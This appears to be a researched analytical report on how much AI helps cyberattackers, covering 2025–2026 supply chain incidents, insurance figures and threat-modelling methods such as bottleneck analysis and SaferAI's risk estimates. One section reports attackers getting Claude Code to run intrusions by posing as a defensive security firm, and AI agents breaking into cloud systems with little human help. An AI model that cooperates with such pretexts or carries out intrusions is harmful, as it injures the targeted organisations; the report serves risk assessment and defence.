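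Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido says that nobody knows who made the original Shai-Hulud worm (quoted in Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026)). News reports often attribute it to TeamPCP, but Eriksen says that TeamPCP only cloned it.

TeamPCP's attacks in March 2026 grew out of an incomplete clean-up at Aqua, the company behind a security scanner called Trivy. Aqua had found a break-in and replaced its credentials over several days. It later explained that the attacker could have used a credential that still worked to copy the new ones, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). TeamPCP added malicious code to Trivy on 19 March.

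LiteLLM is a tool that connects companies' software to AI models. Its developers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, which LiteLLM used in its release process (LiteLLM's *Security Update*). On 24 March the attackers published two poisoned versions of LiteLLM. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) cites an estimate that the attackers collected cloud keys and other secrets from more than 2,500 organisations.

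Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that one developer noticed the malware almost immediately because it kept starting copies of itself until his computer froze. Either a hurried programmer or a model whose output nobody tested could have made that mistake.

The attack on TanStack, a family of packages for web developers, took more skill. In May 2026 the attackers hijacked the project's release pipeline, the automated system that builds and publishes new versions. They extracted a temporary credential from it and used that to publish 84 poisoned versions of 42 packages. According to The Hacker News, TanStack said that nobody had stolen its npm tokens, the longer-lasting keys that developers use to publish. The poisoned packages carried valid certificates of origin because they had come through the project's own pipeline. A researcher at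 Endor Labs blamed the project's settings, which allowed publishing from the whole code repository instead of only one protected part of it.

AI could have helped TeamPCP assemble such an attack. Eriksen calls the group "not especially sophisticated" and thinks it was dangerous because it quickly turned published exploits and research into working attacks. Language models are good at this. The Computer Crime Research Center's *Australian Police Arrest Two Alleged Members of TeamPCP Hacking Group* reports that researchers who have tracked the group think language models make large campaigns easier for inexperienced hackers, but it gives no example.

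TeamPCP also had a way to multiply its attacks without AI. In May somebody published the code of the third version of the Shai-Hulud worm, and TeamPCP soon offered $1,000 to whoever could carry out the largest supply chain attack with it. Amateurs can do more without AI when they start with a finished worm, so the uplift from AI may be smaller than it looks.

The press has sometimes reported AI use that the original source doesn't claim. In the summer of 2026, AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* linked the attacks on axios and three other npm packages to one North Korean group, with medium confidence. In the attacks on axios, debug and chalk, the attackers had deceived a maintainer. Amazon cites an estimate by the security company Wiz that the attack on debug and chalk affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours. Amazon's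 analysts also warn that attackers in general can now generate convincing documentation, development histories and maintainers who don't exist, but they don't claim that this group used AI. The headline of Udinmwen's *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (2026) combines the general warning with the attribution to North Korea.

The second attack on LiteLLM in 2026, on 21 October, relied on a master key that somebody had mistakenly put in a public repository on 27 May. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled that one. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarises the project's own analysis of what happened next. On 10 October the attacker used the key to get an access token with control over all of LiteLLM's code, and then stole two engineers' tokens. LiteLLM had recently relaxed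 a safeguard to let any two engineers start and approve a release, so the attacker used one stolen token to start a release and the other to approve it. The poisoned version received about 49,000 downloads in under two hours.

In the final account of the LiteLLM attack, AI isn't needed to explain how the attacker got in. LiteLLM first suspected that he had taken the tokens from its logs, where Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, sometimes caused them to appear (Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026)). Its incident reports now warn that parts of the early account were wrong or incomplete. Access to AI models may have been one of the attacker's aims, though, since within about four and a half hours he was testing stolen cloud credentials to see which models they could be used for.

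### Attacks that agents carried out

The best-known claim that AI ran a real attack comes from Anthropic. In November 2025 the company reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes works for the Chinese state, had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It said the group had got into a small number of them. The attackers got the model to cooperate by pretending to be a security firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

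Anthropic's estimate that people did only 10–20% of the work doesn't measure hours saved. The same staff could run five to ten times as many operations only if each one took them 10–20% of the time it would have taken without AI. The group relied mostly on standard hacking tools, and some of the tasks, such as scanning networks, take people little time even without AI. Some of the passwords Claude reported didn't work, and some of the secrets it reported were already public, so somebody had to check its results.

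Security researchers raised doubts about Anthropic's whole account. Anthropic hadn't published technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would have let others look for the same attack in their own records. It had also first said that the AI made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands in total, often several per second. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. That objection is weaker now that models have taken over simulated company networks in AISI's tests, but those results don't make Anthropic's account easier to check.

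Anthropic had described a simpler case in August 2025, in which a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Extortion gangs did this long before AI, but it usually took several people. In October 2025, OpenAI said that attackers were using AI to speed up familiar methods and weren't getting new offensive capabilities from its models.

A year later, Microsoft described a much larger operation by Storm-0940, a group it links to China. *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (The Vanguard USA), a summary of Microsoft's report of 21 October 2026, reports that the group used ARTEX. In this free framework, AI agents carry out a break-in from research to data theft with little human help, and they can run on any AI model, including open-weight ones. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation, according to *Chinese-linked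 hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (Singh, 2026).

Storm-0940 first tried to guess passwords. Between 10 and 14 October it made more than 151,000 failed attempts on 327 accounts at eight organisations, about 460 per account. Microsoft saw no successful login from this part of the campaign, as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* reports.

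The group did better with credentials stolen from ConnectWise, whose Cloud Backup service had access to its customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. The group used them to try to get into more than 2,250 customer organisations. Most attempts failed, but in several cases the group gained privileged access to a customer's cloud systems within three hours of first targeting it. Microsoft didn't say how many customers the group compromised, and ConnectWise hasn't explained how the attackers got the credentials (Computer Crime Research Center's *Microsoft Ties ConnectWise Cloud Backup Supply Chain Attack to China-Linked Storm-0940* (2026)).

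Microsoft's report gives a rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute for the attack on the 2,250 customers, but the same figure is also the peak rate of the failed password guessing. Whichever attack it describes, the rate is poor evidence that AI helped the attackers, because ordinary scripts can make attempts that fast. Bulk password guessing was already routine, accounting for more than 97% of the attacks on user accounts in Microsoft's 2025 annual report, according to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* (2025).

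AI probably helped more after the group got in. Each customer's systems are set up differently, so somebody has to work out which permissions lead to control. Agents can do that for many customers at once, while a human team would have to go through them a few at a time. This volume uplift may well have been large, but Microsoft published no comparison with the group's earlier attacks, and the whole operation depended on ConnectWise's credentials. Storm-3168, another group that Microsoft describes as using agents to attack cloud systems, also got in with stolen identities.

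Google changed its assessment during 2026. In February its analysts had seen no breakthrough capabilities, but in November Google Threat Intelligence Group titled its report *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) says that one system in the report wrote and launched exploits without human input. The flaws it exploited already had fixes, so the victims were organisations that hadn't installed them. An attacker with such a system can reach more of these organisations before they update.

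### Why counts of malicious packages disagree

If AI made package attacks much easier, there should be more of them. A Kaspersky researcher told Business Standard that the company detected 19,484 malicious open-source packages in 2025, up 37% from 14,197 in 2024. Sonatype, another security company, counted more than 450,000 new ones in 2025 (Help Net Security's *Open-source malware zeroes in on developer environments*), about 23 times Kaspersky's figure.

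Much of the gap must come from what each company counts. More than half of Sonatype's entries were registry abuse, such as large batches of similar packages published automatically. Attackers also replaced packages soon after the registries removed them, so one campaign could add many entries. Amazon found more than 150,000 packages in one "token-farming" campaign, whose organisers published junk to collect cryptocurrency rewards meant for open-source developers. That campaign had nearly eight times as many packages as Kaspersky counted in the whole year. Even without the registry abuse, Sonatype's count could be around ten times Kaspersky's, so the companies probably also differ in which registries they scan and how they detect malware.

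The number of packages is also a poor guide to the harm. TanStack's 42 packages would add only 0.2% to Kaspersky's total for 2025, and LiteLLM's October release was a single package. Both were far more dangerous than thousands of junk packages that nobody installs.

The 37% rise could have many causes besides AI, including better detection, attackers copying each other's code, and simple scripts that publish junk in bulk. AI could even lower the count. Broken language and thin documentation used to expose many malicious packages, and if attackers use AI to fix those flaws, scanners may miss packages they would have caught before.

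### What the insurance claims measure

Figures from Resilience, a cyber insurer, seem to show a large effect. In the first half of 2026, 85.3% of its losses came from attacks that began with human error, such as phishing, social engineering and transfer fraud, up from 17.7% two years earlier. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) takes the increase as a sign that AI is making the oldest attacks more effective.

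But the share of losses from human error can rise even if those losses don't. Suppose, with invented totals, that an insurer had $100 million of losses in the first half of 2024, including $17.7 million from human error. If losses from human error stayed the same and all other losses fell from $82.3 million to $3 million, the share from human error would be about 85%. The real change was probably less one-sided, but the other categories do change a lot. The share of losses from incidents at vendors fell from 33.5% to 2.3% in one year, according to Mixides (2026), in *Resilience analysis shows AI is strengthening existing cyber attack method*.

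A few expensive cases can also change the result. Ransomware, which locks a victim's systems until they pay, made up only 5.8% of the claims but caused 73% of the losses. Because attacks that began with human error caused 85.3% of the losses, at least 58% of all losses must have come from ransomware attacks that began that way. If some of those attackers had got in through an unpatched server instead, the share from human error would have been much lower, even if phishing had worked just as well. The figures also don't show which attackers used AI or how they would have done without it.

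Resilience also recorded no losses from AI-specific attack methods, a category that covers things like hidden instructions to AI tools, attacks on models and the misuse of agents. If a clerk pays a forged invoice that came with an AI-written email, Resilience counts the loss as social engineering or transfer fraud. The figure for AI-specific losses would therefore be zero even if AI had written every fraudulent message in the 85.3%.

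## How is a threat model for AI-enabled attacks built?

An insurance claim records how much an attack cost but rarely which steps AI made easier. Analysts use threat models to connect the loss to those steps. A threat model describes one kind of attack by its actor, goal, target, steps, required resources and the harm done if it succeeds. For Ines's package, the actor might be a small criminal group that wants money. It has two targets, Ines and the payments firm, and a few weeks of one person's time. The harm is whatever the group can steal before the firm notices.

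The attacker's goal affects which steps are hard. A thief who wants to redirect one large payment may need only an hour inside the payments firm, while a spy who wants to read its records has to stay hidden for months. Both could send Ines the same letters, but AI that only improves the letters would help the spy less, because he would still have to stay hidden.

### The Kill Chain and ATT&CK

Analysts usually take the steps from one of two existing frameworks. The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an attack into seven stages. In Ines's case they would look like this:

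1. **Reconnaissance:** the attacker reads her blog and her exchanges with users.
2. **Weaponization:** he prepares the false login page and the hidden code.
3. **Delivery:** he writes to her as the head of the foundation.
4. **Exploitation:** she types her password into his page.
5. **Installation:** the payments firm's systems install the poisoned release.
6. **Command and control:** the hidden code contacts him for instructions.
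7. **Actions on objectives:** he steals money or data.

The fit isn't perfect, because the victim changes from Ines to the firm halfway through and no stage covers the risk that somebody spots the release before the firm installs it. A supply chain attack needs two chains, one for the supplier and one for the customer.

The other framework is ATT&CK, which the US research organisation MITRE maintains as a catalogue of attackers' behaviour in real attacks. It groups techniques, such as sending a spear phishing attachment, under the tactics they serve, such as getting into a network or taking data out. The Kill Chain gives a quick overview of where an attack might fail, while ATT&CK is detailed enough for designing a test of a single technique. Murray and colleagues split each of their nine risk models into ATT&CK steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a simpler chain,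 adapted from Rodriguez and colleagues.

### What the attacker can afford

The OC1 to OC5 scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in 2024 to help AI companies protect their models from theft. It grades operations, not people, so a skilled group running a low-priority attack may count as only OC2.

| Level | Roughly comparable to | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional experience | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
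| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with state resources | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

AI helps most with whatever an attacker is short of, which differs by OC level. An OC1 attacker who spends twenty minutes on each tailored email could write 120 in a 40-hour week. With AI, their $1,000 budget would cover about 33,000 emails at the $0.03 each that Czybik and colleagues paid, if they already had the software. An OC4 operation can already afford more handwritten emails than it needs, so cheaper ones hardly help. It may gain more from AI that finds unknown software flaws or helps it avoid detection.

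AI also makes the scale harder to apply, because the definitions are based on numbers of people. AISI typically paid $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra to take over a simulated network, which is within an OC1 budget, so an amateur with such a model might have the technical skills of a higher level. The amateur would still lack the servers, contacts and legal protection that a state provides, so a threat model should list skill and resources separately.

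*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports expert ratings of how feasible various techniques are at each level. The experts judged social engineering and software supply chain compromise feasible even at OC1, because these techniques rely mainly on the victim's mistakes. They considered tampering with hardware suppliers much harder for OC1 and OC2. The ratings concern stealing research secrets from AI companies, but if they apply more widely, amateurs could already attempt the first two techniques without AI. AI would then help by increasing how often they try and how often they succeed. However, the experts rated each technique separately, and an amateur who can deceive a maintainer may be unable to carry out the rest of the attack.

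RAND acknowledges that a single scale simplifies a lot. OC3, for example, includes both criminal syndicates and insiders. AI that writes convincing letters may help a syndicate get into a company, but it does little for an employee who already has access.

### DeepMind's search for expensive steps

The Google DeepMind method of Rodriguez and colleagues starts with a "basket" of typical attacks, like the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. The researchers drew on the 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI and on databases of past incidents. They looked for attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI, and settled on seven types:

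- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overloads a system with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection and cross-site scripting, two ways of attacking websites
- zero-day attacks

The researchers then looked for bottlenecks, which they defined as stages that took at least 10% of an attack's total resources. Ten security experts at Google estimated what it would take a Google security expert of median skill to repeat 13 major attacks from 2010 or later without AI. The researchers priced that person's time at $500,000 a year. The last column below, which isn't from the study, shows how many attacks an attacker could afford for the previous price of one if AI made that stage free.

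| Stage | Bottleneck in | Average share of cost | Attacks on the same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 attacks | 35.9% | 1.56 times |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | 1.24 times |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | 1.21 times |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | 1.11 times |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | 1.09 times |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | 1.07 times |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | 1.03 times |

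The 10% rule is somewhat arbitrary. If an attack's costs were spread evenly over seven stages, each would take about 14% and all seven would count as bottlenecks. If an analyst split a stage that takes 18% of the cost into two equal stages, neither would count as a bottleneck, although the attack would be just as hard.

The next step is to test models on the bottlenecks. The researchers used 50 unpublished hacking challenges, and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them: both trivial challenges, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. It did best at avoiding detection (40%) and worst at exploiting software flaws (6%). The researchers concluded that it couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities. Newer models have since taken over whole simulated networks, so this result is now mainly of historical interest. A more lasting problem is that none of the challenges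 tested whether a model could deceive a person. Phishing was in the basket, but every challenge was a technical exercise with a hidden "flag" to find.

The last step is to score how much the model reduces the attacker's costs, based on time, success rate, the skill required and how easily the model can repeat the task on other targets. The paper reports solve rates and a heat map of possible savings, which are not quite the same as this score. Solving a challenge shows that a model can do a task, but the saving depends on what a person would have charged to do it.

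Later papers have also used the idea of bottlenecks. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to single requests by estimating how far an answer would advance an attack and how much skill the task requires. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) treats moving through a network and getting data out as the bottlenecks in its attack chain. It also shows that estimates based on such chains can be unreliable. Multiplying its estimates for the separate steps gives an 8.4% chance of completing the attack, but evidence from AI agents in a simulated network suggests 60%. The paper leaves this sevenfold gap as an open question. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) still lists bottleneck analysis among the projects researchers should take on.

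### Do cheaper steps lead to more attacks?

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main risk from advanced AI in cyberattacks is a collapse in the cost of stages that used to be expensive. The word "expensive" is important here. If a stage takes a share *s* of an attack's cost and AI removes a fraction *r* of that stage's cost, the same budget pays for

$$\frac{1}{1 - s \cdot r}$$

times as many attacks. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for AI developers, gives the example of a task that takes 20% of an attacker's time. Automating it completely would allow 25% more attacks. By the same formula, free delivery would allow only 9% more attacks like the 13 in the survey. Making a cheap step cheaper therefore changes little. In tailored phishing, by contrast, research and writing are nearly the whole cost, and AI can make them hundreds of times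 cheaper.

A small saving can still matter if it makes an attack profitable. Suppose an attack costs $100 and brings in $95 on average. If AI removes a step that costs $8, the attack becomes profitable. But this only adds targets worth between $92 and $100 to the attacker, since less valuable targets remain unprofitable and he would already have attacked more valuable ones. NIST warns that the simple formula can be wrong in either direction. The number of successful attacks may grow more slowly than the formula suggests if each additional target is harder than the last, or faster if cheaper attacks attract new attackers.

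Cost estimates also leave out some of what holds attackers back. The survey priced the work of a Google expert, who may need three days for something a novice couldn't do in a year. The novice lacks skill, and AI that provides it makes the attack possible rather than cheaper. Time can be an obstacle even when an attack takes little work, as in the XZ attack. States often have tools left over from earlier operations, and RAND points out that one more attack costs them much less than building everything from scratch, so cheaper tool-making may help newcomers more than established state groups.

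Another weakness of the comparison with inflation, well known to economists, is that people buy more of a product when it becomes cheaper, so an old basket of goods no longer reflects what they buy. Attackers could switch methods in the same way. If AI made it easier to deceive maintainers, a basket based on past attacks would give too little weight to the fastest-growing attacks. The researchers plan to keep updating the basket, but that would help only if they noticed the switch in time.

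### What official bodies and AI companies recommend

NIST advises developers to list "threat profiles" before training a model. Each profile names the attacker, the chain of tasks, the model's relevance to each task and the resulting harm. The developer then estimates how much risk the model adds beyond the tools attackers already have. DeepMind's method covers the middle of this process in more detail, but it doesn't estimate how many people would attack or how much harm they would do.

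NIST also distinguishes three ways a model can help attackers. *Automation* lets each attacker launch more attacks, and *accessibility* lets more people attack. Both are volume uplift. *Attainment* means that attacks succeed more often, which is efficacy uplift. Separating the three makes it easier to see what a test leaves out. For example, a test that measures only how fast an expert works with AI does not measure accessibility. According to the guide, automated tests are less mature for social engineering than for hacking, because testing social engineering requires measuring how people react.

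The guide is voluntary, and its second draft isn't final. NIST closed the consultation on that draft in March 2025, the last step listed in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, focuses more on decisions about particular models. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) discusses thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities call for further tests or stronger safeguards. It says companies must also weigh the benefits to defenders, which DeepMind's cost score leaves out. The Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the baseline an open question that might benefit from common industry practices. Until companies agree on a baseline, two of them could test equally capable models and reach different conclusions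 about the added risk.

Analysts' grades, like those in the NCSC's 2024 forecast, cover social engineering and are quicker to produce, but a grade such as "moderate" can't be multiplied or tested.

### A threat model for deceiving a maintainer

None of DeepMind's seven attack types is a supply chain attack, and Rodriguez and colleagues mention such attacks only as one way to deliver malware. Yet their survey included SolarWinds, a 2020 attack in which hackers put malicious code into an update to widely used network software. Including this case raises the average cost of the final stage from $16,500 to $525,000. One possible reason is that thousands of organisations installed the update, and the attackers then had to select and break into the few they cared about. If so, supply chain attacks may have different bottlenecks from the seven types.

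The table below applies the method to Ines's case, using invented times that add up to 100 hours. The attacker is a capable professional working alone (OC2).

| Step | Usual cost | Bottleneck? | AI's likely effect | Test that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a suitable package and maintainer | 20 hours | Yes | Large saving | Time people on the same search with and without AI |
| Invent the foundation | 15 hours | Yes | Some saving | See whether maintainers can tell real organisations from invented ones |
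| Correspond with the maintainer | 12 hours | Yes | Large saving | Have consenting maintainers write to a person or an AI for several weeks |
| Get the password | 3 hours | Not by cost, but nine in ten maintainers refuse | Unknown | Count how many of them give up a dummy password |
| Write the hidden code | 45 hours | Yes | Large for novices, smaller for experts | Measure how long reviewers take to find code written with and without AI |
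| Publish the release | 1 hour | No | Very small | Not worth testing |
| Find and use the firm's systems | 4 hours | No | Small | Time people on simulated systems |

If AI cut the search and the correspondence to two hours each, a successful attempt would take 72 hours instead of 100, so the attacker could make about 1.4 times as many in the same time.

But most attempts fail. If nine in ten maintainers refuse, he needs to approach ten on average. For each one, he repeats the search, the correspondence and the request for a password, which takes 35 hours without AI and 7 with it. If he can reuse the foundation and the hidden code, the other steps add 65 hours overall. One success takes him 415 hours without AI and 135 with it, so the same amount of work produces about three times as many successes. At 40 hours a week, the time per success falls from over ten weeks to just over three, which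 fits the "several weeks" of an OC2 operation much better.

The 10% rule would also have pointed to the wrong step. Writing the hidden code takes more time than any other step in the table, but if AI only halved that time, one success would still take about 393 hours. If AI saved no time but persuaded two maintainers in ten instead of one, a success would take 240 hours. The most valuable test for this attacker is therefore the one with the dummy password, even though the step it measures takes only three hours. A novice who can't write the hidden code would fail however many passwords he collected, so for him the test with the reviewers matters more.

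The example assumes that the attacker loses only time when an attempt fails. NIST advises developers to distinguish tasks that an attacker can retry freely from those where a mistake may expose him, and this task falls somewhere in between. A maintainer who realizes the foundation is fake may warn others about it by name. If the attacker had to invent a new foundation after every refusal, one success would take 550 hours without AI and 270 with it. The uplift would fall from about three times to two, unless AI could also invent the foundations quickly.

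## Can the uplift be put into numbers?

With AI, the attacker in the last example needs 135 hours of work for each successful attack on a package like Ines's, instead of 415. This doesn't tell anyone how much harm AI adds in a year, because that also depends on how many people attempt such attacks, how often they try and what each success costs the victims. Risk modellers multiply these factors:

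$$\text{yearly harm} = \text{actors} \times \text{attempts per actor} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

The chance of success is itself a product, with one term for each step of the attack:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(s_1) \times P(s_2 \mid s_1) \times P(s_3 \mid s_1, s_2) \times \dots$$

The vertical bar means "given that". The third term is the chance of getting through the third step after getting through the first two, which can be very different from the overall chance of getting through the third step. A clerk who already believes a message comes from her director is much more likely to make a payment than the average clerk.

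The formula isn't new. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe a forerunner called Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR, which estimates how often attacks come, how often they get through and how much they cost. What AI adds is a second set of values for the same factors. Two of the three kinds of uplift are then simple ratios:

$$\text{efficacy uplift} = \frac{\text{chance of success with AI}}{\text{chance of success without AI}}$$

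$$\text{volume uplift} = \frac{\text{actors} \times \text{attempts per actor, with AI}}{\text{actors} \times \text{attempts per actor, without AI}}$$

### An invented fraud

Suppose 100 fraudsters pose as suppliers, and each tries 20 companies a year. Half of their messages reach somebody who can approve a payment. One in ten of those people believes the message, and 40% of those who believe it get the payment through. Each attempt then has a 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 2%, chance of success. At $50,000 per success, the fraudsters cause $2 million of harm a year.

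AI then makes the messages more convincing, so 25% of the people believe them, and lets each fraudster try 40 companies. Later, the companies start checking every change of bank details by phone, which cuts the last step from 40% to 10%.

| | Attempts | Chance of success | Successes | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2,000 | 2% | 40 | $2 million |
| With AI | 4,000 | 5% | 200 | $10 million |
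| With AI and payment checks | 4,000 | 1.25% | 50 | $2.5 million |

Before the checks, the efficacy uplift is 2.5 and the volume uplift is 2, so AI multiplies the harm by five. How much of the extra $8 million comes from each depends on which you count first. If you count the better messages first, they add $3 million and the extra attempts add $5 million. If you count the extra attempts first, they add $2 million and the better messages add $6 million.

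Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of 2.5 is 57% of the logarithm of 5, and the logarithm of 2 is the other 43%, so efficacy accounts for 57% of the rise and volume for 43%, whichever you count first. These shares don't show how much harm a defence would prevent, though. A defence that made the AI messages no more convincing than the old ones would cut harm from $10 million to $4 million, which removes three quarters of the increase.

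The payment checks bring the harm almost back down to the original $2 million. But without AI, the same checks would have cut that $2 million to $500,000, so AI still multiplies the harm by five. The uplift can therefore be large even when the harm is modest, and a defence can work well without reducing the uplift.

### SaferAI's nine attacks

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues, a team led by the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, published the most detailed attempt so far to estimate the factors in the formula. They chose nine kinds of attack and used threat reports, crime data and case studies to estimate each factor without AI. They then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI of a given ability, as measured by two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.

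Experts judged how the benchmarks related to the factors. A typical question was how likely a criminal group would be to complete one step of an attack if its AI could solve every exercise up to a certain difficulty. Nine experts answered such questions for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For each number, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers at a workshop and revised them. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, one scenario could require 50 sets of estimates from each expert both before and after the workshop.

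That was too slow to do for all nine scenarios, so for the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, answered the questions in the roles of five invented experts. For every scenario, a Monte Carlo simulation then drew random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them, repeating this many times to get a range of possible harm.

| Attacker | Attack | Estimated change in yearly harm with AI |
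|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and business email compromise | Largest increase |
| OC2 | Data theft with bought passwords | Increase |
| OC2 | Stealing logins to sell to other criminals | Increase |
| OC3 | Denial of service | Increase |
| OC3 | Ransomware against small companies | Increase |
| OC3 | Ransomware against large companies | Decrease |
| OC4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Increase |
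| OC4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Increase |
| OC5 | Espionage | Decrease |

Seven increases out of nine are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers left out attacks for which they expected AI to make hardly any difference. They also assumed that every attacker used AI and that no safeguards hindered them. If only half of the fraudsters in the invented example used AI, the harm would be $6 million instead of $10 million.

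The two decreases are probably at least partly errors. The simulated experts argued that unreliable AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, which may be true to some extent. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and this alone can lower an average. For quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues calculate the average as

$$\text{average} = \frac{\text{lowest} + 4 \times \text{most likely} + \text{highest}}{6}$$

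Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline damage is most likely $1 million but could be anything from $0.5 million to $19.5 million, which gives an average of $4 million. If a simulated expert's estimate with AI is most likely $1.25 million, and between $1 million and $3 million, the average is only $1.5 million. The typical attack is worse with AI in this estimate, but the modelled harm falls sharply. Murray and colleagues saw the same effect on single factors in several of the other scenarios, so some of the seven increases may be too small.

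### How far to trust the estimates

Human and simulated experts both worked on the scenario of ransomware against small companies. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if the number of attackers and the damage per attack were each 70% lower, the total damage would be about 11 times lower. The human experts estimated a far larger rise in total harm than the simulated experts did, at times by more than a factor of ten.

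It isn't clear that the humans were closer to the truth. Their average was so high partly because of a few extreme values, and it lay above at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes. But the simulated experts made a more obvious mistake by sometimes predicting that attackers would gain less from a more capable AI, even though the question said that it could do everything the weaker one could.

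The result most relevant to social engineering, the one for amateur phishing, relies entirely on simulated experts. Their stated rationale was that AI can already research people and write them personal emails. That is a fair summary of the published research, but a language model trained on that research adds no new evidence. Its training may also have included misreadings of the research, such as the claim that AI raises click rates from 12% to 54%. The estimates for deceiving people also relied on the two hacking benchmarks because there was no suitable test.

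The number of attempts per attacker was not the main cause of change in any of the nine scenarios. This seems to conflict with the phishing experiments, where AI's clearest advantage was that one person could write to far more people. The simulated experts thought that a shortage of servers and the fear of being caught would hold attackers back. Part of the conflict may come from the definition of an attempt. If one attempt is a campaign of thousands of emails, an attacker can double the size of the campaign without making more attempts.

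None of the nine scenarios was a supply chain attack, so the study has no figure for attacks like the one on Ines.

The estimates are also dated. "State of the art" in the study means October 2025, when the best models solved 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes an AISI estimate from February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks that models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, a pace of about sixfold a year. Murray and colleagues also estimated the harm from an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, a scenario that may now be more realistic. Those totals were significantly higher, but the experts were guessing about models that nobody had yet used.

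Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but they think the results can still help to rank risks. Even a ranking is doubtful, though, because humans estimated one scenario and a model estimated the rest, and the model tends to give much lower numbers than humans do.

### What the multiplication leaves out

Better estimates wouldn't fix everything, because real attacks don't always behave like a single row of steps.

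In the invented fraud, AI raised the share of people who believe the message from 10% to 25%, and the last step, in which 40% of believers pay, stayed the same. But the old message wouldn't have convinced the additional 15%, so they may have more doubts and be less likely to pay. If only 20% of them paid, the yearly harm would be $7 million instead of $10 million. A modeller who changes one step therefore has to check whether the later steps change too.

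A more convincing message also helps less when attackers can try again, as with the phishing emails sent to a whole company. If the fraudster writes to ten people who react independently and needs only one to believe him, AI raises his chance at this step from 65% to 94%, a factor of about 1.4 instead of the 2.5 for a single attempt. Murray and colleagues asked their experts to allow for repeated use of the same step in their heads, and acknowledge that this made the questions harder and may have made the answers worse.

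A second way in has a similar effect. If an attacker can either deceive an employee (10%) or use a stolen password (30%), and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is

$$0.1 + 0.3 - 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.37$$

Suppose an attacker tries two independent routes to the same goal, one with a 10% chance of success and the other with a 30% chance. The chance that at least one works is 37%. If AI raises the first route's chance to 25%, the total rises to 47.5%, an uplift of less than 1.3 times. A model that included only the first route would give an uplift of 2.5 times. The SaferAI models allow for alternative techniques within a step, but not for wholly different paths to the same goal.

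Supply chain attacks cause a different problem, because one success can reach thousands of victims. A thousand separate frauds, each with a 2% chance of earning $50,000, have an expected harm of $1 million. A single attempt to poison a popular package, with a 0.1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, has the same expected harm. But the frauds will cause close to $1 million of harm nearly every year, while the attack on the package will almost always cause none and very occasionally cause a disaster. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount, and say that modellers should treat rare catastrophes separately.

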